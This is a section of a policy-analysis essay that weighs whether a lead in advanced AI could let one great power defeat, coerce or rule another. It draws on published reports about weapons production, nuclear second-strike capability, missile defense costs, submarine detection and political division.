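A new design must be turned into a working weapon before soldiers can use it. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms needs factories, production methods and thousands of small decisions. People and organizations disagree about those decisions, and AI cannot resolve the disagreements by calculation alone.

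Chinese military writers describe similar problems. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from journals and newspapers connected with China's military. The writers concentrate on using AI to find and hit targets faster and to improve supply, but they also complain of too little data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know little about AI. Yet one professor at a Chinese military university hopes AI will create a new "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries, so Americans are not alone in hoping for a large lead. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not reflect what the army does.

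To see why production matters so much, suppose the leading country makes 1,000 advanced drones a month and its rival starts making equally good ones nine months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's drones | Rival's drones at the same rate | Rival's drones at twice the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 9,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| 36 | 36,000 | 27,000 | 54,000 |

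The leader's relative advantage is greatest in the first nine months, when it also has the fewest drones. After that, its advantage shrinks even if both countries produce at the same rate. A rival with better factories overtakes it after 18 months. The leader therefore has to produce very quickly, keep improving its designs, or find a weapon so effective that a small number is enough.

Research at RAND, an American policy institute, suggests that numbers may matter more in future wars. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends, among other things, that the US military use AI for mass and deception. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes an example from the report in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a First World War-era model, presumably Lanchester's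 square law, which gives great weight to numbers. China already makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so an American lead in AI might not be enough to win such a fight.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) gives the most detailed reply. Its author, Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, even without better robots. Much of the cost of a rocket or satellite comes from office work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

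Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales another 21 to 22 percent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI did all the research and office work for free, total costs would fall only two- to threefold. A tenfold saving would also require AI to cut production costs by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that AI could achieve some of this because production costs include engineers' salaries and overpriced parts, but a tenfold saving still looks optimistic without better robots.

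Cyberweapons would not need to be built in factories. Weisiger agrees that cyberwarfare is the area where AGI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin. But he notes that no cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. The most critical systems are also often air-gapped, meaning they are not connected to outside networks.

The slower the leader is, the more time its rival has to act. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a country facing defeat to consider sabotage or missile strikes on data centers. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that such threats are credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and there is no obvious point in AI development at which to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that leaders may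 dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, although they might risk war if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

Pruet and colleagues explain that if AI benefits the leading country gradually, the country behind has little reason to attack, because it can tolerate the result. If the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage suddenly, waiting may look worse than war. A sudden gap would thus be the most useful to the leader, but also the most likely to provoke an attack before it opened.

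To settle this question, researchers could measure how long it takes to get from an AI-assisted design to several thousand working weapons, and what each one costs. The first American Columbia-class submarine is a useful baseline. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that its construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. If countries with advanced AI still need a decade for such projects, their rivals will have time to respond. If those countries need only a year, Pimpale's forecast will look much more likely.

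### Whether the weaker side can strike back at the stronger side's homeland

A small country with nuclear weapons can threaten a much larger one, whereas the Khalifa had no way to threaten London even when he was losing at Omdurman. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and 2 percent of China's. Its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by either, and it has kept them despite America's much larger arsenal.

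This protection depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. Fearon thinks AI could take that ability away only by enabling a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect missile defense, and he considers both unlikely.

An attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks that carry missiles, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. Thousands of machines and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody could rehearse in full. The defender could make this harder by adding decoys, moving submarines into large lakes, or hiding weapons on the seabed or inside the attacker's own country.

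Pimpale argues that such a strike has been too expensive rather than impossible, and that cheap engineering could change this. The plan would have several parts:

1. Radar satellites look for the faint wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers look for submarines up to 200 meters down, though only in clear weather.
2. Underwater drones follow the submarines once the satellites have found them.
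3. The same radar satellites track missile trucks on land.
4. Very accurate missiles destroy the submarines, trucks and silos. Missiles fired from submarines on low paths could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, which would leave the defender little time to launch.
5. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit shoot down whatever the defender still manages to launch.

Better accuracy would also allow smaller warheads with little fallout. Pimpale thinks this might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands, and that leaders might then be more willing to attack.

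The two arguments can be compared with a simple formula. Suppose the defender has N launchers with one missile each. Let p be the chance that the attacker destroys any one launcher, and d the chance that its defenses stop a missile from a launcher that survives. If these chances are independent, the probability that no missile gets through is:

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))ᴺ

With 100 launchers, the results are:

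| Chance of destroying each launcher | No missile gets through, without missile defense | No missile gets through, if defenses stop 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.003% | 37% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

Without missile defense, an attacker who could destroy each launcher with 99 percent certainty would still probably suffer a nuclear strike, which supports Fearon. But Pimpale is right that a good defense makes a large difference, because the attack no longer has to be nearly perfect. Even with one, the attacker would face about a one-in-ten chance of losing at least one city. The formula also assumes that each launcher has only one missile, which favors the attacker because a single submarine can carry many. And one unexpected fault in the attacker's satellites could save many launchers.

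Missile defense also depends on cost. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender can build missiles for less than the attacker spends to stop them. The tenfold reduction Pimpale forecasts would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the defender could still add cheap decoys. Pimpale also imagines interceptors at $100,000, which would reverse the advantage, but that would take a hundredfold reduction.

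Submarines may be the most uncertain part of this argument. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's progress, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia submarines had been deployed. One possible route they mention is that AI helps discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which could make magnetic detectors practical at sea. No one has confirmed such a discovery. Unlike China and Russia, the United States has no nuclear missiles on trucks, so it relies more on submarines and could lose more from a breakthrough in detecting them.

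AI could help the defender as well. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* concludes that defenders could probably preserve their ability to retaliate by constantly innovating, but at the risk of a destabilizing arms race. Pimpale replies that a country far behind in AI could not keep up. It could try to sabotage the leader's AI or negotiate limits on satellites and interceptors, but the leader would have little reason to agree.

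Rendall and colleagues doubt confident predictions on either side. They compare people guessing whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas guessing how people might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason for caution, but some limits on what an AI could do don't depend on its intelligence. Fearon's example is a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI can know the choice in advance without information about the toss.

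The most direct evidence would come from navies trying to track their own submarines for weeks at a time, and from tests of interceptors against large numbers of missiles and decoys. Governments will keep most of those results secret, but outsiders could still watch the price of interceptors, the number of sensor satellites in orbit, and whether nuclear powers start moving their launchers or building more. A country that did so might only fear losing its deterrent, but Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear alone could make it quicker to fire in a crisis.

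### Whether the weaker side is divided

The United States and China both have serious political conflicts, but unlike the Aztec Empire, neither contains armed states that could join an invader. Internal divisions would therefore help an attacker much less than they helped Cortés, unless AI could deepen them.

Fearon expects AI to help small groups and governments spread distrust, which would make it harder for a society to act together. He considers it fanciful that AI could persuade large majorities to support whatever its owner wanted. Weisiger likewise doubts that any message could persuade soldiers and officials to act against their core interests.

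Some evidence on the other side comes from a 2026 paper, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, which Rendall and colleagues cite. But changing someone's opinion in an experiment is much easier than getting a general to disobey orders in a war. A better test would be whether AI campaigns change what people do, over months and against an organized response. Evidence that such campaigns had caused officials to defect or soldiers to refuse orders would make the colonial comparison much stronger.

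A country might also split over its own AI. Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a superintelligence would gain extraordinary power at home as well as abroad. If rival groups fought for control of it, one of them might ask a foreign government for help, as princes in Awadh and Peru did. This is speculative, but easier to imagine than a province changing sides.

### Whether the aim is defeat, coercion or rule

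A gap too small for conquest could still be enough for a more limited aim. Britain did not need to govern China to win the Opium Wars, since it mainly wanted trade and open ports. A modern great power might likewise want only to win a war over an island or make its rival back down.

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if its army is losing. States have long struggled to impose their wishes on nuclear-armed rivals, according to an 80,000 Hours interview about AI and nuclear deterrence.

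The argument is weakest where neither side's survival is at stake. Fearon accepts that AI could help a country take less important territory, and notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. In such a war, even a few months' lead in AI might decide the first battles, and the loser might accept defeat rather than use nuclear weapons. AI seems more likely to decide a war between great powers in this way than by helping one conquer the other. Such a war would still be dangerous, because both governments might care enough about Taiwan to keep escalating.

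Pimpale expects a country that could launch a disarming strike to gain enormous leverage without launching one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the more extreme premise that China would expect American superintelligence to remove its ruling party or end its great-power status. If Chinese leaders believed this, even a modest American demand could look like the first step toward that outcome, and they might risk almost anything to resist it. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle ordinary disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

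Ruling a defeated great power would be the hardest aim. Colonial governments needed local people to tell them who owned what and who was organizing resistance. AI might reduce that need, and some of the national security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed fear that governments will use it for pervasive surveillance and to suppress dissent. But the experience of the 101st Division in Iraq suggests that an occupier gets some of its best information from people who choose to help. The question is whether an occupier with advanced AI could collect taxes, enforce orders and prevent revolts with far fewer local allies than earlier occupiers needed. Evidence from a foreign occupation would be more useful than evidence from a government watching its own citizens, because a government at home already has officials, police and many supporters.
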